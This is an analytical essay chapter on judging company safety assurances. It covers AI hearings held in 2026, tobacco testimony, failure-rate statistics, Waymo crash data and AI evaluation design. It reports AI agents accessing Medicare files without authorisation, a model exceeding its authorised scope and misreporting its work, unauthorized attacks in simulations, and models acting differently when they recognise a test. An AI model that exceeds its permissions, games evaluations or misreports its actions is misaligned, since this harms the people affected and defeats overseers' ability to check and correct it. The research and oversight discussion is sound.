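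*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, uses records of 74,082 US congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. About a quarter of the witnesses were government officials, and about 9% came from individual corporations. The committee's chairman, who belongs to the majority party, has the final say over most invitations, though the minority can call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) describes legislators choosing witnesses who suit their political goals, which can distort what a committee hears.

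Even so, committees invite different people when they want to learn. Before they have a bill, they call more officials and more researchers from universities and think tanks. Once they have a bill, they call more trade associations, unions and membership groups, partly to build a case for it. A committee that wants to test a company's assurance would probably do better to hold its hearing before drafting a law. We can't tell from the invitation lists whether members listened to the experts they called.

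The same researchers also measured how much "analytical information" witnesses gave, meaning statements that could be shown to be false if they were wrong. The measure counts these statements whether or not they are true. The six questions to the heater's maker call for statements of this kind. In *Bureaucrats in Congress* (Ban, Park and You, 2022), they found that government officials gave significantly less analytical information when the president's party did not control Congress. Congress can compel officials to appear, but officials still decide how much to share. Other kinds of witnesses showed no such drop, so the result is not direct evidence about companies. But it suggests that witnesses become less specific when they expect the committee to use their answers against their own side, as a company facing regulation might.

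Ban and colleagues cite research by Eldes, Fong and Lowande, who found that hearings on the conduct of government agencies can be both confrontational and informative.

The members' lack of expertise is harder to overcome. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, describes legislators as politicians who have to rely on what other people know. Anyone can ask the six questions, but it takes some knowledge to judge whether 400 heaters and 30 nights are enough. The US Congress had its own advisers on such matters, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it abolished the office in a 1995 reform. Afterwards, the committees that had relied most on Congress's own information invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, perhaps because they no longer had staff who knew whom to call.

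## Hearings: what committees have drawn from companies

On 14 April 1994, the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, asked each of them, yes or no, whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. Six said they believed it was not addictive. The seventh, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, said that cigarettes and nicotine did not meet the "classic definition" of addiction because they did not intoxicate people.

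These answers were almost no evidence about nicotine, because a man who runs a cigarette company would probably give the same answer whether or not it is addictive. The Surgeon General had already concluded in 1988, from published research, that it is. Henry Waxman, who chaired the subcommittee, asked Andrew Tisch of Lorillard whether he stood by an earlier statement that he did not believe smoking caused cancer. Tisch said he did. Waxman then asked whether he understood how isolated this left him from the scientific community, and Tisch said yes.

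Wyden's wording also let Johnston choose a convenient definition of addiction. His definition had some basis, since the Surgeon General's 1964 report had called smoking a habit rather than an addiction. It would have helped him less if Wyden had asked how many smokers fail when they try to quit, or whether R.J. Reynolds had ever studied nicotine's effects on animals.

### When the documents arrived

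The testimony became useful once people could compare it with company files. In May 1994 the *New York Times* reported on leaked papers from Brown & Williamson, whose chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had been one of the seven witnesses. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it. The memo does not prove that Sandefur lied, because he may never have seen it or may have disagreed with it. But the company could no longer suggest that nobody there had ever thought nicotine was addictive.

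The subcommittee also gained a witness, Victor DeNoble, who had studied nicotine for Philip Morris in the early 1980s and found that rats would press a lever to get it. The company closed his laboratory in 1984, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from talking about the work. Philip Morris released him from the agreement at the subcommittee's request, and he testified two weeks after the executives. That request probably did more to inform the public than the question about what the executives believed, because the company had to agree or refuse, and within days everyone could see whether it had kept its word.

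Federal prosecutors investigated the executives for perjury over their sworn testimony but never charged them. The executives had said "I believe", so a prosecutor would have had to prove what each of them privately thought. In the government's civil case, Judge Kessler also had the documents, and she found in 2006 that the companies had known nicotine was addictive despite their public denials.

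After three hearings on AI in October 2026, the public has the companies' answers but few of their files, roughly as it did in April 1994. The most useful answers later will be those that a test log, an email or a date could contradict. Claims about what a product did can nearly always be contradicted this way, descriptions of a process sometimes can, and statements of intention or belief rarely can.

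### New York: asking for a number

On 5 October the New York City Council asked AI companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI replied, "What matters is the commitment to safety."

The council had asked how large a risk was, and OpenAI replied by describing what it intended to do. The subjects are similar enough that many listeners would probably miss the switch, as most viewers did in Rogers and Norton's first experiment. OpenAI may have meant that a council can influence a developer's conduct even if nobody can calculate the risk. That would be reasonable, but the reply did not say how well OpenAI finds and fixes hazards.

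OpenAI also has its own standard, which calls for an "extremely strong case" for human control. "Extremely strong" is imprecise, but a company can write a case down, which gives a questioner more to work with. The council could therefore ask whether OpenAI has written one for the models it now sells, who judged it strong enough, and whether anyone outside the company has read it. The council could also ask to see the document, and it would be useful to learn if none exists.

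Google answered that the science cannot yet give precise probabilities. Other scientists can confirm or dispute that. The answer also limits what Google can claim elsewhere: if it cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe, it cannot cite an estimate as evidence that the chance is negligible.

Still, someone can know that a risk is small without knowing its exact size. Nobody knows the exact chance that a new kettle will burn down a house, but people have used kettles so many times that it must be tiny. The most capable AI models have no such record, so the council could reasonably have asked for a range. If a company said the chance of a catastrophe from its next model was between one in a million and one in fifty, that answer would be extremely imprecise, but the council could still decide that the top of the range was too high.

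It could also have asked what level of risk would stop a release. A company that sells a model has decided, at least implicitly, that the risk is low enough. It should be able to say what it means by "low enough", even if it can't say exactly where the model falls. If the company has never discussed this, it has been releasing models without setting a limit on risk.

The council also asked companies to promise not to release a model that had failed an outside test. Such a promise would be much easier to check than a commitment to safety, but a company that simply answered "yes" could still evade it by choosing an easy test or a lenient tester, or by slightly changing a failed model and calling it a new one. To prevent this, the council would need the company to name the test, the tester and the failing score before anyone runs the test, and to say whether a modified model must be retested.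 A company could also fairly object to an unconditional promise, because a badly designed test can fail a harmless model.

### Sydney: three dates

The hearing in Sydney the next day dealt with an incident from June 2026, when agents that OpenAI had built gained access to files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, told the Australian government in September, and apologized at the hearing.

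The apology may be sincere, but the dates are more useful because investigators can compare them with OpenAI's logs, the government's records of who opened the files, and the message in which the company gave notice. If the logs showed that an engineer had noticed the access in July, OpenAI's account would be false, even if no one at the company had meant to mislead.

The dates also show that OpenAI went at least a month, and possibly three, between June and August without knowing what its agents had done with the Medicare files. If a committee had asked OpenAI in July whether its agents had opened any of these files, the company could truthfully have answered "none that we know of".

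A company's count of its incidents is therefore always out of date. If a developer's agents get into a system without permission once a month, and the developer takes two months to discover each case, it will know of only ten of the twelve cases at the end of a year. The count will also leave out any incidents the company never discovers. To interpret the count, a committee should ask how long the company took to discover each known incident, and whether its own monitoring caught it or somebody outside complained.

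The delay between discovery and notice is a separate question, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. Going by the months alone, with discovery in August and notice in September, the delay could have been anywhere from one day to nearly two months. Jackson's account puts it at weeks. A company may need some time to work out what its agents touched, and a hasty report can be wrong. But a government can't protect the people whose records are in the files if it doesn't know about the breach, and a company can send a first warning before its investigation is complete. A committee should ask for the exact dates, which would show whether OpenAI was establishing the facts or withholding them.

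### Westminster: what the companies answered

A week later, four companies testified to a committee of the House of Commons. The committee had written to them on 22 September. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists three questions that members might ask:

- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model needs independent safety testing, or should the law require it?
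- Do companies accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, such as a model deceiving people or copying itself without permission?
- What prevents competition from causing a race to the bottom in safety, and which international requirements should be mandatory?

According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), the letters contained ten questions, including some on access to models and training data and on whether executives should be personally liable for releases they approve.

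The three published questions are mostly about what the law should be. An executive can answer them at length without disclosing how often the company's models have deceived anyone. The answer to the second could be checked if the committee instead asked, "How many such incidents have you had in the past year, and whom did you tell?"

The committee's notice of the session, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists three panels scheduled an hour apart on the afternoon of 13 October. The first included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The second was for the four companies, which gave each about 15 minutes, and the third was for government officials. Three of the companies' witnesses had "policy" in their job titles, and none appeared as the person who runs their company's tests.

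Members put the former employees' evidence to the companies immediately. This let the companies respond in public, but members lost the advantage of asking first and revealing the evidence later. The loss was probably small, because much of the evidence was about culture rather than a particular document. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the former employees described commercial pressure, and contracts and financial arrangements that discourage staff from raising concerns.

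People who resign over safety are not a representative sample of a company's staff, and those who think its precautions are adequate have less reason to testify. However, the committee can ask for any contract that restricts what employees may say without deciding whose view of the culture is right. It can also ask the company to release a named person from such a contract, as the subcommittee did with DeNoble in 1994.

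The table lists several of the companies' answers, each with a possible follow-up question. The answers come from LBC and from the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

| Answer | Kind of answer | Possible next question |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: of its deployed models, "we think they are safe" | Belief | Which harms do you mean, and how often do they happen? |
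| Anthropic: it has "rigorous" safety processes, with mitigations in place | Process | Which mitigations have testers got past, and how often? |
| Anthropic: its Mythos model finds tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month | Checkable claim, about capability | How many of them has somebody fixed? |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't refuse enough" | Checkable claim, without a figure | What score did it need, and what did the model now on sale score? |
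| Anthropic: it would withdraw a model if a British agency gave convincing evidence of danger | Intention, with a condition | Who decides whether the evidence is convincing? |
| OpenAI: it could halt the training or release of a model that it controls | Claim about its own powers | Which of your models do you not control? |

Lord Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic, said "we think they are safe" but also admitted that the company was still learning a lot about how people use its models, and that real harm was possible if a model helped someone to create biological or chemical weapons. He may see no contradiction if Anthropic considers the remaining risk tolerable. But he did not tell MPs how much risk Anthropic was prepared to tolerate on the public's behalf.

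His concern about weapons also had support from outside Anthropic. While the companies were testifying, Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, gave his annual speech on threats nearby. He said that the misuse of AI for biological weapons had not yet happened but was the risk he gave most weight, Infobae reported.

OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also changed slightly between two accounts. In September, its head of safety systems said the model did not stay within its authorized scope or report its work properly. In Parliament, its vice-president Tom Duff Gordon said the model did not refuse enough. Both may describe the same fault, since an agent that stays within its scope has to refuse work outside it. The test results would settle this, and would also let MPs compare the shelved model with the one OpenAI released.

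The two promises to act on a warning are more specific than a commitment to safety, but both companies qualified them. They told MPs that they cannot always switch a model off, because other firms may run it on their own computers. Anthropic would also act only if it found the warning convincing. If a company and an agency sincerely disagreed about the danger, the model would stay on the market.

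### What the officials admitted

The government gave the clearest answers of the afternoon. Henry de Zoete, the director of the AI Security Institute, said that it does not certify, approve or reject models. He acknowledged that it cannot stop a company from releasing a model the institute considers dangerous. The institute also depends on companies to hand over their models voluntarily. When an MP asked Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, whether the whole system was voluntary, she said that for the moment it was.

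This makes the companies' answers look weaker. Anthropic had said it would act on convincing evidence from a British agency, but the AI Security Institute may be unable to gather that evidence unless the company gives it the model. The promise New York's council wanted would have little effect in Britain, because the institute does not issue failing grades. A company could truthfully say "the AI Security Institute tested our model" even if the results alarmed the institute.

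The officials were describing a weakness in their own government's arrangements, and they had no product to sell. They had little to gain by inventing the weakness, so their answers are more credible than praise for the same arrangements would have been.

### The split over binding rules

Members also asked whether safety rules should be mandatory. Booth-Smith said they should, and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon said some elements should be, beginning with incident reporting, and that relying on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan. When asked directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed the fact that Britain already had regulators for individual sectors and so was not starting from scratch.

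These answers show which companies are willing to say publicly that they should face legal duties, and a later committee can compare what OpenAI and Anthropic said with what they do when Parliament drafts a bill. The answers are not direct evidence about the safety of any model. Google DeepMind could oppose a law and still make safer models than a company that supports it, and a company might favour binding rules because they would burden its competitors more than itself.

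Duff Gordon expressed OpenAI's support for mandatory incident reporting a week after the company had apologized in Sydney, where the discovery in August and the notice in September were on record. OpenAI can report incidents promptly without a new law, so its conduct after the next incident will be better evidence of its view of reporting than its answer to the committee.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, told Wired that the session was meant to expose the companies' differences and show that people could not trust voluntary self-regulation. He therefore had a conclusion in mind, which may have influenced the choice of witnesses and questions. That is a reason to be careful with his description of "disarray among the tech giants", in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Two companies supported binding rules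 and two avoided endorsing them, which is a disagreement about policy. De Zoete said that his institute can't block a release, and Byrne's aim has no bearing on whether that is true.

### Different limits, each company its own judge

The committee of seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats published its findings on 18 November. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL's summary, the evidence showed that the companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

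This is the committee's most important finding about company assurances. Suppose three heater makers all say, "We would never sell an unsafe heater." The first considers a model unsafe if it causes more than one fire per 100,000 heaters a year, the second more than three, and the third more than ten. If a model causes five, the first two makers would consider it unsafe, but the third would sell it and still be keeping his promise. A buyer who hears the same sentence from all three cannot tell which limit each maker uses.

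Even the strictest limit may not help if the maker also counts the fires. If the first maker hears about only one fire in six, he will record a rate of about 0.8 for the same heater, which is below his limit of one, so he will sell it too. A common limit would therefore solve the problem of different limits but not the problem of self-assessment.

The finding holds whether or not any current model is dangerous. The public cannot tell from "we would not release an unsafe model" what the company would refuse to release. A company could partly fix this on its own by publishing its limit for release, each model's result and the method it used.

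The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report on the inquiry so far, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Five of them restrict what outsiders can find out:

- No law gives public bodies a right of access to models.
- Nobody independent has to verify a company's claims about safety.
- Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
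- They do not have to report incidents.
- Employees who speak out have too little protection.

Four of the other gaps concern controls on what companies do and compensation for harm, and the committee proposes a regulator with legal powers to deal with several of them. The tenth gap is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee could not get that definition by questioning companies, because they aren't entitled to decide it. It says such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", which is close to ISO/IEC's view that society sets the level of tolerable risk. Until ministers define it, a company asked whether its model is safe has to use its own limit.

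The committee also warns that the AI Security Institute's voluntary arrangements do not guarantee action when public and company assessments of a model differ. When a company says it "works closely" with the institute, it is therefore worth asking what happened the last time the two disagreed.

The committee wants stronger safeguards partly because people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and it estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. By Onora O'Neill's standard, checks that reassured people without catching dangerous models would be worse than none. The committee's proposals mostly avoid this mistake, because they would require companies to substantiate their claims and would give evaluators meaningful access.

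### Questions that had no scientific answer

Some of the questions at these hearings were unfair to the companies, or at least required knowledge that no one has. Google's answer in New York was good if it was accurate. A council that treats "we don't know" as an evasion encourages the next witness to make up a number. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten million, with no method behind the figure, will probably sound more competent than one that says it cannot give a figure, even though the unsupported figure is worse information for the council.

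Independent officials are uncertain as well. On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It gave no probability either, although it does not sell AI models and has its own experts and tests. This makes it more plausible that the companies also lack a reliable estimate.

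A witness can still use uncertainty as an easy way to avoid a question, by saying that the science is young even when the question has an answer. Committees can often detect this by asking something narrower. Nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but a developer can count how often its agents left their authorized scope in last month's tests. If the witness says he is uncertain about that too, either the company hasn't counted or he doesn't want to say. A candid witness should also be able to name what is missing, such as a test that nobody has designed yet, and what result would change his mind.

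The choice of witness also matters, because a head of policy may not know the score a model needed in a refusal test. He can still promise to send it by a given date, and the committee can publish the reply or report that none came. The committee has said it will track commitments and return to unanswered questions, so the hearing of 13 October may still lead to figures that no witness gave that day.

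When Byrne questioned Burnham on 30 November, he said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence published by an evaluator about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good reasons to redact such material, for example to keep a weakness from attackers, and Byrne did not describe what was missing. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments had to intervene. He had just proposed that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies. MPs could hold him and Anthropic to that principle by asking whether these experts would see the redacted passages.

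## Tests and use: what trials and operating records can show

A committee that obtains a company's test log may find thousands of trials and no failures. That is far better evidence than a statement of belief, but the true failure rate could still be higher than most people would guess.

Suppose a product fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. Its chance of getting through one trial is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

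(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

**upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials**

A product that completes 3,000 trials without a failure may still fail as often as once in 1,000 uses. Statisticians get this limit, a 95% upper confidence bound, from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of failure-free trials. If people use the product 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day.

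| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean trials | Failures a day in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically none | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 100 |

The clean record all but excludes the first rate and is strong evidence against the second. It barely distinguishes between the last two, although one means a hundred times as many failures as the other. The likelihood ratio between them is only 1.35, which would raise someone's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 57%.

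One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. A company that then repairs the fault has to start counting again, because the earlier trials were of a different product.

The heater's maker claims at most one fire per 100,000 heaters a year. He ran 400 heaters under towels for 30 nights without a fire, and for those 12,000 heater-nights the rule gives an upper limit of one fire in 4,000. If a household leaves laundry on its heater ten nights a year, that limit equals 250 fires per 100,000 heaters a year. His sales record is stronger evidence, with three fires in 400,000 heater-years. But at this level of confidence, three fires are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9 per 100,000 a year, so even a complete count would not establish his claim.

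### Failures too rare to wait for

Some safety-critical systems must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, a figure discussed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand machines running day and night.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) argues that ultrahigh dependability requirements often lie at or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating reliability is more often the obstacle than achieving it. The paper also explains that someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. By the same reasoning, its chance of running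 a million more is about one in a thousand. A mathematical proof about the code might justify more confidence, but the added confidence would come from the proof rather than the failure-free hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover this distance without a death:

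*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so a record of no deaths would be informative. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Showing an improvement takes much longer. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. If they were 5% safer, the figure would be 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

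The blog Driverless Future objects that the calculation counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. By the blog's own figures, correcting this would increase the required driving by about 9%, which does not change the conclusion.

Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock put them at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a vehicle matches human drivers on this measure. A developer can therefore learn about injuries fairly soon and hope that deaths follow the same pattern, but they may not if the rare crashes that kill people have different causes from the common ones that cause minor injuries.

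### Waymo: an assurance turned into a measurement

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a safety claim that specifies the harms, places, period and comparison, as such claims should. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets.

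Its published differences imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 180 injury crashes where they would have had about 1,020. With so few serious crashes, chance alone could easily have made the count one or six. If the human figure is exact, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

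The page shows its confidence intervals only in charts, but *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) gives some as numbers for the first 56.7 million miles. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The paper was peer-reviewed, but Waymo counts it among its own publications and supplied the mileage data.

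A study from outside the company reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, looked at crashes that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

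| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: difference | IIHS: difference in reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

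The two studies count different crashes over different periods, so their results for each city may differ, and IIHS had little data from Austin. But the table shows that the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's cars have a slightly higher injury rate in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet the reduction looks much larger in San Francisco because the rate for human drivers is more than three times as high there. Compared with Phoenix's human drivers, the San Francisco cars would show a reduction of 66% instead of 90%. Waymo has a good reason to use local figures, since dense streets are more dangerous for everyone, and it weights those figures toward the districts where its cars drive most.

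Some of the other choices also favour Waymo, though none comes close to removing the difference. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. IIHS had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. It examined 736 crashes from all companies and classified only 22% as reportable. If it had counted twice as many of Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would have been 37% rather than 68%.

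Waymo's benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for a city measuring how the taxis affect its accident figures, but a sober, attentive passenger deciding whether to drive himself would want a stricter one. Waymo cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, done in collaboration with Waymo, that also compared its taxis with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. It found that the taxis had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

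IIHS has some connection to Waymo, whose page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. That is a much weaker tie than paying his salary. IIHS depends more on Waymo's data, since it could calculate a rate only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The company covered nearly all of that distance on public streets, among people who had not agreed to take part in a test, so if the death rate had been high, members of the public would have died before anyone knew it. Waymo also says the comparison is not meant to settle whether its cars are "safe enough", a question it answers by other means before each release.

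### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule of three describes a best case. Phil Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, said in a December 2025 mailing-list exchange titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND paper was dated because later work had explored the limits of such calculations. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a trial.

The trials have to resemble real use, and the heater trial in a bare room did not. Quartz (2026) reports a similar concern about Waymo's cars, which drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence about surface streets in Phoenix but weak evidence about snowy mountain roads.

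The trials also have to be independent. If all 400 heaters had switches from one good batch, the towel trial would be weak evidence about the next batch, even if the trial ran for 300 nights instead of 30. Similarly, an AI developer may write 30 dangerous requests and have software rephrase each one a hundred times. If the model treats every version of a request alike, the developer has 30 trials, not 3,000, and the limit on the failure rate is about one in ten.

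Testers can record only the failures they notice. If they catch only half, 3,000 clean trials provide no more assurance than 1,500 perfectly observed ones. The trials must also have used the version on sale, because a clean record for last year's switch does not cover a new switch from a cheaper supplier.

Testers can sometimes do better than the rule by making their trials harsher than normal use. The maker tests heaters under towels because he expects fires there, and heaters that survive a month under towels should also survive a month on a bare floor. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and accelerated testing for the same reason. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A few dozen well-chosen crashes can be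 more informative than millions of uneventful miles if the simulation is accurate and future crashes resemble past ones.

### What a score on a safety test measures

For AI models, the hardest step is often deciding what counts as a failure. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published advice on building safety evaluations. It wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026).

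One common measure is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Anthropic points out that a model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score but would fail a person in crisis who needed support and a way to reach human help. The company recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

OpenAI found a related problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude models for false statements, because the models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. For example, a model that answers 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 90 wrong makes fewer than half as many false statements as one that answers 950 and gets 190 wrong. But 30% of its answers are false, compared with 20% of the other model's. The first model's developer could truthfully advertise it as more accurate by counting false statements, and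 the second's could do the same by citing the share of answers that are false.

Many tests also stop after one question. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who plans a romance scam and presents it, step by step, as helping a widowed relative meet a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and react to the answers, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

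The length of the test conversations can greatly change a score. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, and a conversation fails when it contains at least one harmful reply, the same model has a failure rate of 1% on single questions and 9.6% on ten-reply conversations. The difference could be larger with a patient attacker, who learns from each refusal, because the replies are then not independent.

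Small design choices can matter too, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options. Anthropic asks developers to document their settings so that others can reproduce a result, and to report statistical uncertainty. If an old model fails 20 of 500 requests and a new one fails 15, the company can announce that its safety score rose from 96% to 97%, but chance would often produce a gap that size between two equally safe models.

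Developers increasingly use AI models to grade answers because people cannot read them all. These graders may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from the same company, and they may pass a harmful answer because it contains a warning. In one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to manipulation, Claude models performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 once the testers allowed for the grader's mistakes. Anthropic recommends checking such graders' judgments against those of human experts.

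In October 2023, Anthropic's post *Evaluating AI systems* already described many existing tests as limited indicators of safety. The 2026 post still doesn't show how the models now on sale would score on the better tests.

### Reading safety into a test result

The result of a well-designed test can still fail to support the claim a company bases on it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers publish results that often look strong, then conclude that the model is not too dangerous, usually without explaining how the conclusion follows from the results. A heater maker would do the same by reporting a surface temperature of 140 degrees and calling it acceptable without saying why.

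Epoch AI, a research group, examined tests of dangerous biological knowledge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that these tests arguably miss the physical obstacles to making a weapon, such as the need for laboratory skill. A high score therefore does not show that a model could help an amateur succeed, and Epoch AI found the evidence for that weak. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions, because the results made the risk plausible. That is a sensible response to an unclear test when the possible harm is severe.

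Tests also cannot show the full extent of a model's abilities once it passes nearly all of them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the model Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, most of the relevant tests had stopped being informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. These staff know the work well and use the model, but they talk to each other, so their answers are not independent, and their employer had an interest in the result.

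Anthropic concluded that its later model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous, and said it was "moderately confident" of this. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, replies that current methods do not strongly support such conclusions. In one method, the auditing game, a team looks for a flaw that another team has deliberately put into a model. Success shows that the auditors can find planted flaws, but Anthropic's conclusion requires that they would also find natural ones. Those may be harder to spot, and it remains uncertain how well the method detects them.

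### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a heater, an AI model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human baseline was 92%.

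*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) presents evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and experiments that varied this awareness showed that it reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the 0.4% figure does not show how much.

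Under the rule of three, a trial doesn't count if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. If 99% of trials are like this, 3,000 clean trials include about 30 that count, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The tester usually doesn't know which 30 those are. Running more trials doesn't help if the model recognises every one as a test.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) considers whether deception could significantly distort its findings. The points it considers include the model's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation and the continuity of its behaviour after release. The first point becomes less reassuring as models improve, while the second is more durable because the test was supposed to predict behaviour in real use.

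Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. That may partly explain GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations. If a model attacks a system it has identified as simulated, that does not show it would attack a real one.

### The incidents of July 2026

People who test an AI agent's hacking ability rely on an assurance that the agent will not harm anyone outside the test. In July 2026, two developers reported that this assurance had been false.

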